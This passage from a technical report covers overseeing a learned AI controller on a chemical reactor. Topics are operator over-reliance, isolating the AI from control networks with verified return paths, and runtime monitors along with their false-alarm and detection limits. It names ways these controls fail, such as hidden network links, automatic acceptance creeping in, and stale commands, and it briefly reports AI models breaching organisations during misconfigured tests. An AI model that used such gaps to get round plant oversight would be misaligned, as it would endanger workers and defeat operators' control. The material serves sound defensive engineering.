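A larger experiment outside process plants showed a similar loss of judgement. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. More accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones degraded it by more than 100%. Notes on the relevant patient data barely helped, even when they did not support the AI's prediction.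 This result suggests that explanations of AI outputs, which CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend operators ask for, are a weak safeguard by themselves.

The control-room studies relied on students, but wrong AI advice can also mislead experienced professionals, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build confidence, much as a successful pilot project would in a plant. When the supposed AI later suggested a wrong category, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

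Some evidence suggests that people can also be too sceptical of advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, says plant operators are obliged to turn off a system whose behaviour they cannot explain.

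Participants in the identification task answered before they saw the AI's answer, which may explain part of the difference. For decisions that allow time, such as setting an hourly production target, plants could likewise have the operator enter a value before the recommendation appears. Operators can also be too sceptical, which is more dangerous with warnings than with production targets, because rejecting a correct warning may lead to the loss of the reactor, while rejecting a good target only loses some output.

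The experiments differ in how often people accepted wrong advice, but none supports the claim that human review makes the AI harmless. If an operator missed 85% of dangerous recommendations, as Ung's result would imply, a layer of protection analysis could credit that operator with preventing only 15% of the resulting accidents. An alarm flood is a severe test for students, and trained operators with more time should do better. The team should measure how well its own operators catch dangerous recommendations before it credits them as a layer of protection.

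### How advisory operation deteriorates

Operators can come to approve the AI's advice routinely, even when they begin with good intentions. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, cites research in which people monitored highly reliable systems less well, and notes that experts become complacent as well as novices. Operators may therefore scrutinize a better adviser less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A screen that accepts advice with one click but requires a written reason to reject it adds that kind of effort.

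An assessor can look for approval times too short for a real check. If comparing a recommended feed rate with the coolant flow and a second temperature reading takes thirty seconds, a log full of four-second approvals shows that nobody made the comparison. A high approval rate is harder to interpret, because operators should approve good advice. A better test is to insert wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and count how many the operators catch. The Ohio State team likewise recommends testing people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and poorly.

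Sound advice can also be out of date by the time the operator acts on it. If the reactor is warming by 5 °C a minute, advice based on a reading of 82 °C is already 10 °C behind after two minutes. Diagnoses can go out of date too. Ung's tool issued its first diagnosis after three alarms and revised it after six, nine and twelve, so a student who acted on the first diagnosis was relying on only three of the eventual twelve alarms. In the system that Abbas and colleagues tested, a button blinked whenever the suggestion changed. A stronger design gives each recommendation an expiry time and repeats the safety check when the operator accepts it. The assessor should compare the time of the readings behind each recommendation with the time of the operator's action, and check whether the operator accepted any advice after it had expired.

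An advisory AI that sends too many alerts can worsen the problem it was meant to solve. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further errors. Ung describes an alarm flood as typically more than ten alarms in ten minutes. If the plant raises eight alarms in that time and the AI adds four messages, the operator faces a flood that neither system's statistics would show. The assessor should therefore count alarms and AI messages together for each operator. Another sign of too many alerts is that operators acknowledge a large share of the AI's alerts without doing anything else.

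Loss of manual skill is harder to detect because it develops slowly and has no effect until the AI is unavailable or an operator has to take over from a failed controller. The control-room experiments cannot show how fast it happens, since their scenarios lasted less than twenty minutes. CISA and ASD's ACSC list skill loss among the risks of heavy reliance on AI, and recommend that staff keep practising manual operation and learn to check AI outputs by other means, such as separate sensors or their own senses. An assessor can ask when each operator last ran the reactor without advice, and compare results from unassisted drills with those from before the AI was installed. Without that baseline, an owner will struggle to show that operators have kept their skills.

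Advice can turn into automatic action through small changes made for convenience. The software first fills in the recommended setpoint so that the operator only has to confirm it. Later, someone adds a timer that accepts the recommendation if the operator doesn't respond within thirty seconds. The AI can now change setpoints without human approval, but the plant's hazard study still treats it as advisory.

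Abbas and colleagues propose a more deliberate version of this change. Their extended system would predict when an operator is likely to fail, then suggest that the operator let it automate part of the recovery. This could help an overloaded operator, but it would also give the AI more control during an upset, when conditions may be furthest from its training data and the operator has least time to refuse. This change needs a new hazard study, even if the operator still has to press a button. The assessor should look for automatic acceptance settings and any account that lets the AI write to the control system, check whether the hazard study covers them, and treat any permission newer than the latest study as a clear warning sign.

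## Isolating the AI from control and safety networks

An AI remains advisory only if it cannot write to the control system. Network isolation enforces this by restricting which machines the AI's computer can reach. If the owner wants the AI to send setpoints, engineers can also use isolation to limit the AI to a few named values. However, an AI controller needs some path back into the plant, and any such path can carry a mistaken command.

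### The levels of a plant network

Engineers often describe plant networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by how close it is to the physical process. Levels 0 to 3 contain operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. The table follows the version used by CISA and ASD's ACSC, with equipment from the reactor example added.

| Level | What it contains | At the reactor |
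|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Temperature sensor, feed and coolant valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The flow controllers that move the valves |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screen and alarms |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | A historian, the database that stores past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers used for production planning |

The learned controller would probably sit at level 2 or 3, since it chooses setpoints for the flow controllers at level 1. If a vendor hosts it in the cloud, it is outside the plant, and its commands have to cross every boundary down to level 1.

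The levels classify equipment by function but don't specify which machines may communicate. The reactor's flow controllers and its safety logic both work close to the valves, but the AI should be able to reach only the flow controllers. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, therefore divides the levels into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the controlled connections between zones. Cisco notes that this division should be based on a security risk assessment. At the reactor, the safety instrumented system would have its own zone, with no conduit to the AI.

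### How a measurement gets out

Suppose the vessel is at 81 °C at 10:00. The reading goes from the sensor to the local controllers, then to the operator's screen and the historian, and the AI needs a copy too.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a "push-based" design, in which a plant computer sends that copy out, because the AI then has no standing access to the plant. The plant's firewall can refuse all incoming connections. If the AI's computer fetched the copy itself, the firewall would have to accept incoming connections at all times, and anyone who took over that computer could use them. The copy can go to a demilitarised zone, a buffer network where the plant leaves data for outside systems to collect, so the two don't connect directly. The agencies want any new connection for an AI to go through the zone the plant already has.

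Ordinary network connections carry replies even when the plant opens them, so a push-based design still relies on correct software settings. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, removes the reply channel. In a hardware version, the plant side has only a transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so no setting can reverse the flow. Software versions give weaker assurance. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that one-way flow is difficult to enforce strictly with the publish-and-subscribe messages of OPC UA, a widely used industrial communication standard. When a drawing shows a "diode", the assessor should ask what blocks return traffic and whether a wrong setting could unblock it.

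With one-way transfer, the plant gets no confirmation that its readings arrive. If the 10:01 reading goes missing, the plant won't resend it, and the AI may keep using 81 °C. Numbering the readings lets the AI's computer detect the gap and stop issuing commands.

Copying data can also disturb control if it fills the network. In a fictional example about generator maintenance, CISA and ASD's ACSC require that data collection stay below 80% of network bandwidth.

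### How a command gets back

A one-way gateway suits offline analysis, but the reactor's learned controller has to change two setpoints every minute, and opening the firewall for it would undo the isolation. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, has published a design for this problem called NAMUR Open Architecture. NAMUR describes a second communication channel that runs beside the existing control system without affecting it, so the design suits plants already in operation.

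NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) summarises the recommendation for the outward path. NE 177 defines three security zones: core process control, on-site monitoring and optimisation, and off-site monitoring and optimisation. A security gateway passes data out of the core but not back in. The recommendation also sets two protection profiles, BASIC and EXTENDED, for different levels of security. A separate component, Verification of Request, provides the return path. ZVEI (2021), the German electrical industry's association, lists AI among the uses for the exported data and says the verified return path can close the optimisation loop.

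A separate recommendation, NE 178, defines Verification of Request as a fixed sequence of steps. Zhao and colleagues, who built a working version, count six steps. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the reactor.

| Step | Question or action | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who sent the request, and may they make it? | Only the learned controller's own certificate counts, and only for feed and coolant |
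| Request verification | Is the request complete? | Both setpoints must be present |
| Mapping | Which plant variables would it change? | The list contains two setpoints; the trip limit is not on it |
| Propagation | Hold the request until the plant side collects it | The request waits in a queue |
| Acceptance | Is the plant ready for the change? | Reject it during start-up or while an alarm is active |
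| Mapping verification | Are the resulting values allowed? | Check each setpoint against its range |

A request that fails one step does not reach the next. The mapping step contributes most to isolation because it limits the return path to a short list of permitted changes. A request to alter the trip limit fails there, even with valid credentials, because the system has no entry for it. The sender doesn't need to know how the plant works inside. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* explains that the sender learns the status of its request without receiving internal plant information.

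The checks can take the plant's state into account. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024), based on the draft of NE 178, models a water tank where an outside application can only request to open or close the inlet valve. The plant rejects a request to close the valve if the water is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. A fixed list of permitted commands cannot express this rule, because the same command is acceptable at some water levels and not at others.

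The operator also needs a way to shut off the return path, ideally a switch on the plant side that the AI's computer cannot reset. Shutting off the path leaves the last two setpoints in effect unless something replaces them, so the same switch should transfer control of the reactor to the fallback controller.

### How well the return path has been shown to work

Zhao and colleagues tested their system on a laboratory module. It carried out one valid request, which set a stirrer motor to 700 revolutions per minute. In seven other cases, it made no change and logged a reason. One of these cases was an empty queue. The faults in the others included an unknown sender, an operator without permission for that setting, a missing description, a required person absent from the plant and a value outside the allowed range.

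These results show that each check runs and can stop a request that breaks its rule, but not how many dangerous requests would pass every check, which matters more for a learned controller. The team triggered the requests by hand because the link to the cloud was unfinished, and the paper gives no response times. An owner who wants to send setpoints every minute would have to measure how long all six steps take.

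Zhao and colleagues exempt an optimiser that runs on the gateway itself from authentication and authorisation, because only the system's manager can install it. That is a good reason to believe the software is genuine, but a genuine learned controller can still request a change it should not be allowed to make. Authorisation limits what each sender may change, so a learned controller should go through that step even if it runs on the plant's own gateway.

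Industry still has little experience with the return path. In November 2021, ZVEI expected NE 178 to follow "soon", but Zhao and colleagues cite the recommendation as a 2025 publication and say that industry has not yet fully put it into practice. They mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) invited specialists to join a new working group on Verification of Request by 16 January 2026. For now, the steps are best treated as a sensible design that still needs testing at the plant in question.

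### Separation on one computer

Separate computers for the AI and its checks take up space and cost money, so some designs run both on one machine and isolate them with a hypervisor. A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that divides a computer into virtual machines, each of which behaves like its own computer. The type used for this runs directly on the hardware, beneath any operating system.

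*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two virtual machines. One runs the neural network under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, and the designers assume that anything in it may fail or come under attack. The other reads the sensors, drives the actuators and runs the safety checks. Engineers decide in advance which processors, memory and devices belong to each virtual machine, and the hypervisor enforces that division while the system runs. The two machines exchange data only through channels the engineers have defined.

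Even when the AI cannot access the other side's memory, both sides still compete for the same hardware. A neural network that floods the memory connection can delay a safety check without touching its data. The hypervisor in this design therefore reserves memory bandwidth for each side and divides up the cache, the processor's fast temporary memory. It also monitors the virtual machines from outside, where malicious software on the AI's side cannot tamper with the monitoring, and it can shut down a faulty side and restore a trusted copy.

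Engineers still have to measure how much delay communication between the two sides adds. Both sides also share a circuit board, a power supply and the hypervisor, so one fault can stop both. A hypervisor may still be acceptable for separating a learned controller from the software that checks its requests, because the trip can act if both fail, but the trip should stay on its own hardware.

### What the government guidance advises

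The voluntary guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners in December 2025 advises owners to ask vendors whether a product can run on site or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and to specify in the contract when the operator can switch off AI features. Under the guidance, every AI-enabled process needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from ordinary user and machine accounts, so that investigators can tell which changes it made. Several of the companies that contributed sell network security products, but the central advice, to avoid permanent inbound access, doesn't depend on those products.

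The guidance is more detailed about data leaving the plant than about commands entering it. Its worked example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can only read plant data. It warns that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, and it advises limiting such control unless a person is in the loop.

That advice partly conflicts with NE 178, which, according to Pakala and Diedrich, calls for the acceptance step to run automatically. At the reactor, automatic checks seem better for individual commands, because an operator who had to approve two setpoints every minute would soon approve them by habit. Human approval is more useful for infrequent decisions, such as adding a third variable to the list the AI may change.

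CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, assumes that an attacker is already inside. Under "zero trust", a machine gets no privileges merely because it is on the plant's network, and the system checks the identity and context of each request. This is useful for a learned controller at level 2 or 3, because a traditional firewall would not stop it from reaching neighbouring machines.

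CISA also warns that applying office security measures wholesale to plants is neither reasonable nor feasible. Plants run continuously, which leaves few chances to install updates, and some old equipment cannot tolerate even a routine security scan. An owner may therefore be unable to make an old flow controller check who is sending it commands. The check has to sit in front of the controller instead, and the network must prevent commands from bypassing it.

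### What isolation cannot stop

Isolation restricts where a command can come from and which variables it can change, but it doesn't check whether the command is wise. In the stuck-sensor example, the learned controller keeps receiving a reading of 78 °C and requests more feed and less coolant. The request comes from the right sender, is complete, names two permitted variables and stays within both ranges. If the acceptance step uses the same stuck sensor, the plant appears slightly cool and ready for the change, so the request passes all six steps and the vessel heats towards the trip temperature.

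The feed limit and second temperature reading from the hazard study could catch this request, and an owner can build both into the return path, but a stronger firewall would not help.

Isolation also doesn't stop people from typing in bad advice from an AI that has no connection to the reactor. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest putting recommendations from such systems through the plant's existing change procedure, which at least requires a review and leaves a record. Automatic value checks should sit close enough to the flow controllers to check typed setpoints too.

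### How isolation fails in practice

A plant's network drawing may omit some connections. For example, a vendor may have fitted a mobile modem to a gas analyser years ago for remote support, and nobody removed it when the contract ended. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some plant devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so an owner can add an outside link just by replacing a part. CISA lists unrestricted vendor access and compromised software updates among the ways attackers have entered networks. Updates deserve attention at a plant with a learned controller because each retrained neural network has to be brought in from outside, and carrying it in on a memory stick bypasses even the best one-way gateway.

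The assessor should inspect the cabinets and record real network traffic instead of relying on the drawing. A simple test is to disconnect the documented link during a planned stop. If the vendor's display keeps updating, there is another link.

Test environments need the same inspection, because a boundary that exists only in software settings fails when those settings are wrong. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed the breaches, which occurred during misconfigured evaluations, though not in industrial plants.

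Shared engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to write control logic and load it into the controllers, are harder to eliminate. If one workstation serves both the basic process control system and the safety instrumented system, it connects two zones that the network design keeps apart, and installing the AI's software on it gives the AI a possible route to both. In 2017 attackers used Trisis, which CISA lists among the malware built to target industrial systems, to compromise the safety controller of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The safety system should have its own workstation. It should also have its own accounts, because CISA identifies shared passwords and login systems as a way for attackers to move from office networks into plant networks.

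Two computers with no network connection can still fail together. If the learned controller and the timer that detects late commands share a power supply, a supply failure stops both, and the missing commands go undetected. The timer needs a separate supply, or an output that transfers control to the fallback controller when the timer loses power.

A shared clock is a less obvious problem. Suppose the return path rejects any command more than one minute old. If the plant's time server jumps back by three minutes, a three-minute-old command looks new, and in that time the vessel could have heated from normal running to the trip point. The plant can avoid relying on the clock by numbering each set of readings and accepting only commands that include the latest number, so that it rejects old commands even when the time server is wrong.

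The link can also fail in the middle of a command. To increase production, the learned controller raises feed and coolant together, and if only the new feed value arrives, the vessel gets more reactant without the extra cooling. Zhao and colleagues forbid partial execution for this reason. But their one valid test changed a single motor speed, so it could not show what happens if the connection to the controllers drops between two writes. Raising coolant before feed, and lowering feed before coolant, provides some protection because an interruption then leaves the reactor with too much cooling for a while. This is safer than too little cooling, provided the fallback controller takes over before much unreacted material builds up.

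Resending a command after a lost connection can be just as risky. The system built by Zhao and colleagues accepts relative changes, such as a 30% increase in feed, and calculates the new value from the current one. If the first request succeeded but its confirmation was lost, resending it would raise the feed by 69% in total, since 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. Resending an absolute setpoint would only set the same value again.

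Their queue also keeps requests through a power cut. The plant-state and value checks come after the queue, so an old request is checked against current conditions, but it could pass both checks and still be wrong for a vessel that has since warmed up. Each request carries a timestamp, but none of the four sample rules for a complete request tests how old it is. For the reactor, the safer rule is to empty the queue after any interruption and make the learned controller start again from fresh readings.

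## Building monitors that detect failure

A request can pass every check on the return path and still heat the reactor towards a trip, so the plant also needs runtime monitors. Adelard sorts them into three types. Environment monitors check whether the controller's inputs are within the operating envelope. Health monitors check whether the model's internal state suggests uncertainty. Behaviour monitors check whether the controller's outputs, and the plant's response to them, stay within bounds.

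### Where the controller may act

Adelard uses two regions to define the boundary that a monitor enforces. The safe region, which comes from the hazard analysis, contains the conditions in which the plant stays safe. The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI works. The operating envelope (Adelard's "operational envelope") should lie inside both.

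Suppose the reactor's safe region ends at the 95 °C trip, and the supplier tested the controller between 74 °C and 88 °C. The owner might let it act between 76 °C and 86 °C. At 90 °C the vessel is still safe, but nobody has shown that the controller works there, so the fallback controller should already be in charge. The upper limit must also leave the fallback enough time to cool the vessel before it reaches 95 °C.

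Adelard warns that performance isn't guaranteed even inside the effective region. Owners could restrict the AI further, to inputs that engineers have tested, but it would then lose much of its ability to extrapolate. That loss would probably be smaller for a reactor that stays near 80 °C most of the year than for a vehicle that encounters a new scene every second.

### Environment monitors

The simplest environment monitor checks each reading x against a range and a maximum rate of change:

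L ≤ xₜ ≤ H and |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ r

For the vessel temperature, L could be 76 °C, H 86 °C and r 3 °C a minute. A jump from 81 °C to 85 °C stays within the range but fails the rate check. An engineer can verify these rules on paper.

They examine each reading separately, however, so they miss dangerous combinations. A distance from the training data takes the combination into account. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, one of eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of reinforcement learning:

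D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the set of current readings, μ holds their averages in the training data, and the matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how strongly the readings move together. With two readings, u and v standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

Feed and coolant flow normally rise together. If their correlation ρ is 0.9 and both are two standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is 4.2. If feed is two above and coolant two below, D² is 80, although neither reading is remarkable by itself.

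*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to set the alarm limit. If the data follow a bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. For two readings, the chance that a point from normal operation exceeds a limit c is e^(−c/2), so a limit of 18.4 gives about one false alarm in 10,000 checks. Plant data rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so engineers should also count the alarms that the limit triggers on recordings of normal operation.

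Some designs use this distance to choose between a learned and a conventional controller. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) does this with a distance calculated from a learned summary of the readings, which adds another trained model for the assessor to examine.

The distance measures how unfamiliar a condition is, not how dangerous it is. Low feed with high coolant also scores 80, though it is far less urgent. The stuck sensor shows the opposite problem, since its steady 78 °C reading is familiar but wrong. A check for readings that stop fluctuating would eventually detect the fault, but if that takes ten readings, the reactor will have tripped long before.

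### Health monitors

Adelard describes several ways to estimate an AI's confidence. Developers can train the model to report a confidence value, measure the strength of its output signal, or test whether its output stays stable when the input changes slightly. Another method compares several models. Mittag and colleagues apply it to models that predict the next state, but it works equally well on M versions of the reactor's controller, each trained separately:

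d = (1/M) Σ (uₘ − ū)²

where uₘ is the coolant flow that version m requests and ū is the average. Five requests of 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 litres a minute give d = 0.4. Requests of 42, 45, 45, 48 and 50 give 7.6, which suggests that the training data left the right answer unclear.

Adelard cautions that any such number is an approximation and shouldn't be treated as a probability or used in a reliability calculation, so a reported confidence of 95% doesn't mean a 5% failure rate. The health monitor is almost always part of the AI or dependent on its outputs, which makes it as hard to assure as the AI itself. Five controllers trained on a simulation with a clean cooling jacket may all request too little coolant when the real jacket is fouled, and their close agreement will look like confidence. They would also agree when given the stuck reading of 78 °C. Low confidence is a reasonable ground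 for an early handover, but high confidence should never be used to override an alarm from another monitor.

### Behaviour monitors

A behaviour monitor can check commands against fixed bounds or against rules about timing. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes such a monitor for an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along a runway. The monitor is conventional software that engineers certify separately, and its rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. A rule for the reactor might require measured coolant flow to rise within one minute of any increase in the feed setpoint. This would reveal a coolant valve that failed to respond, even if the feed and coolant setpoints were both sensible.

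The plant's temperature provides a more general check. A simple heat balance predicts the next reading:

T̂ₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + [H − UA(Tₜ − T_c)] · Δt / C

H is the heat from the reaction minus the heat the cold feed absorbs, UA(Tₜ − T_c) is the heat the jacket removes, Δt is the time step, and C is the heat needed to warm the contents by 1 °C. The residual, r = T − T̂, is the measured temperature minus the predicted temperature. The monitor raises an alarm when the absolute value of r exceeds a limit, say 1.2 °C.

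This check can catch the stuck sensor. After the controller raises the feed and cuts the coolant, the flow meters register both changes, and the heat balance might predict a rise of 2 °C in the next minute. The reading stays at 78 °C, so the residual is −2 °C. The residual doesn't show whether the thermometer, a flow meter or the model is wrong, but the monitor can take the learned controller out of service without that information.

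Its weak point is H, because reaction heat depends on the concentration of reactant, which many plants measure slowly or not at all. An error in that concentration looks just like a failure.

### Tests of out-of-distribution detectors

Adelard concludes that owners shouldn't rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and that developers should make the AI more robust to such inputs. Recent experiments largely support the first conclusion.

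Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, tested four detectors on a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's shaft. They disturbed the network's current and voltage inputs in several ways and counted how many samples each detector flagged. Three detectors flagged at least 90% of samples with strong random noise. With the largest constant offset, the best detector flagged about 65% and the Mahalanobis distance detector only about 20%. Offsets matter because even those within the range the network was supposed to tolerate could degrade its estimates.

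False alarms were also frequent. With no offset, the Mahalanobis detector flagged about 3% of samples, which would mean about 43 false alarms a day at one check a minute. The team had tuned the limits separately for each type of disturbance, which a plant can't do because nobody knows which fault will come next. The detectors hardly reacted to frozen or missing inputs, but these affected only about 1% of the samples, so the flag rate couldn't have risen much anyway. Scholz and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection alone may not be enough.

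Mittag and colleagues tested their eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon lander, a standard game for reinforcement learning research. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a faulty moment as more abnormal than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best detector's score for six of the faults.

| Fault | Best score |
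|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | 0.998 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 |
| Altered response to one particular command | 0.636 |

No single detector achieved all these scores, and an owner has to choose a detector before the fault occurs. Averaged over all nine faults, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.649. The highest average, 0.874, came from a detector that compares the observed next state with predictions from learned models. The reactor's temperature residual uses the same idea. The ranking is a reason to monitor how the plant responds as well as how familiar its readings look, although results from a game are weak evidence about reactors.

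A designer can reasonably use out-of-distribution detection to catch large departures from normal, but shouldn't count on it for small offsets or delays. Adelard's advice on robustness helps with some of these. For example, Scholz and colleagues suggest adding artificial offsets to the training data and leaving any remaining offsets to runtime monitoring.

### Results on process data

Fault-detection research in the process industries has a longer record, most of it on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on the plant's 53 variables. A set of linear regressions, each predicting one reading from all the others, was the most accurate on 11 of the 17 reported faults. For one fault in the reactor's cooling water, it scored 99.7%, against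 87.1% for plain limits at three standard deviations. For another fault in the same cooling water, the plain limits did slightly better, with 72.3% against 69.8%.

These percentages are accuracies, which count both correct alarms and correct decisions not to raise one. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) reports a fault detection rate, the percentage of faulty samples that a detector flags, and a false alarm rate, the percentage of normal samples that it flags. Accuracy alone can be misleading because the fault in a standard 48-hour test file begins after eight hours, so a detector that raised an alarm at every sample would be right 83% of the time.

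The published results also leave out the hardest faults, which a plant can't exclude. Ammar Khodja and colleagues report no results for faults 3, 9 and 15. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), most studies exclude these three because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. That study included all 20 faults, and its average score was about 0.77 on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

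Changes of product also make faults harder to detect. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tested detectors on an extended Tennessee Eastman simulation with 28 faults and three operating modes. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of faulty samples detected with the share of alarms that are real. A single detector for all modes scored 0.46, and separate detectors for each mode averaged 0.53. The single detector had to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal. At the reactor, the monitor should receive the current product from the production schedule and load the matching limits.

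Simulated data are also cleaner than real plant data. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) calls the Tennessee Eastman data considerably better behaved than real process data, and *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) says that such simulators miss the noise and irregular faults of real plants. *NoBOOM* addresses this with labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. After comparing detectors on the simulated plant alone, Hartung, Franks and colleagues had recommended those that reconstruct normal readings. A broader comparison led by Hartung added two pilot plants. According to Blakely's *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), it found much lower scores on the real data and no method that was consistently best.

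Blakely's own experiment comes closest to what an assessor needs because it fixes the false alarm rate first. It tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on recordings from a real liquid sodium test loop, with artificial disturbances added to both. At most one normal sample in 1,000 could trigger an alarm, or about three false alarms a day with a check every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each kind flagged.

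| Disturbance | Classical, simulated | Classical, real | Neural, simulated | Neural, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Old readings in place of live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors lost nearly all their performance on the real plant. The classical ones did much better, but the comparison favours them somewhat. For each disturbance, Blakely picked the best of four classical detectors but the best of only two neural ones. A plant would have to run several detectors to match the table, and their false alarms would add up. Blakely also tested the detectors on a period that was part of their training data, and the recordings included no start-up or shutdown, so performance in service could be worse.

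A plant needs monitors that measure different things. One classical detector uses only changes in readings, so it couldn't detect a constant offset, and it rated frozen sensors as more normal than healthy ones. A detector that compares levels found those frozen sensors easily, because Blakely had frozen them far from their usual values. Both detectors could miss the reactor's sensor, which was stuck at 78 °C.

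### False alarms

The reactor's controller acts once a minute, so a monitor that checks every command makes 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 checks a year. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the plant gets about 53 needless interventions a year, roughly one a week. If the controller fails twice a year and the monitor's coverage is 95%, there are an average of 1.9 true alarms a year, so only about 3.5% of the alarms are real (1.9 / (1.9 + 52.6)).

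| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 526 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 78% |

Blakely's alarm budget corresponds to the first row. Better coverage barely changes these shares, because even if the monitor in the second row caught every failure, only two of its 55 alarms would be true.

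Each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. During normal operation, a reading that follows a bell curve falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. With 53 independent readings, the number in the Tennessee Eastman data, at least one would be outside its limits in 13% of normal samples. Real readings move together, which lowers the figure, but engineers still need to set a false alarm rate for the whole set of monitors rather than for each one.

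A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. This would eliminate almost all of them if successive checks were independent, but the cause of a false alarm often lasts more than a minute. If a quarter of false alarms persist until the next reading, about 13 a year remain. Waiting the extra minute could use up 5 °C of the 15 °C between normal running and the trip.

If nothing else is done about false alarms, somebody will probably loosen the alarm limit. Suppose normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Raising the limit from 1.2 °C to 1.5 °C cuts false alarms from about 33 a year to one every three years. But for a failure that shifts the residual by 1.4 °C, it also cuts the chance of detection at each reading from 75% to 37% and raises the average wait from 1.3 to 2.7 minutes. In a fast upset, 2.7 minutes is nearly all the time before the trip. The assessor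 should ask for the history of every alarm limit and expect each increase to come with a new estimate of coverage.

### Late detection

Coverage counts only failures that a monitor detects in time, so the detection rates in most studies don't measure it. Suppose a fault lasts ten hours and a detector flags every sample after the first hour. The detector's fault detection rate is 90%, but its coverage of a runaway that takes six minutes is zero. The Tennessee Eastman data have one sample every three minutes, and in a fast upset the reactor could trip between two samples.

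Average delays can also mislead. Mittag and colleagues measure delay from the start of the fault to the next alarm. If a detector never raises an alarm, they use the end of the run as the alarm time, so the average combines slow detections with misses. A false alarm just after the fault starts also counts as a quick detection. For the reactor, a more useful result would be the share of failures detected within one minute, within two minutes, and before the fallback controller's last chance to act, each at a stated false alarm rate.

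### Slow drift

A gradual change may never produce a reading that looks abnormal. Suppose deposits reduce the jacket's heat transfer by 0.1% a day. The controller compensates by adding coolant, so the vessel stays at 80 °C and nothing seems wrong until the coolant valve is fully open and can't supply any more.

The heat balance can reveal the change if the monitor adds up small residuals. Say the model expects the jacket to remove enough heat to cool the vessel by 2.5 °C a minute, which the reaction normally balances. After 200 days the jacket removes 20% less than the model expects, and the residual is 0.5 °C, well below the 1.2 °C limit. A cumulative sum keeps a running total instead:

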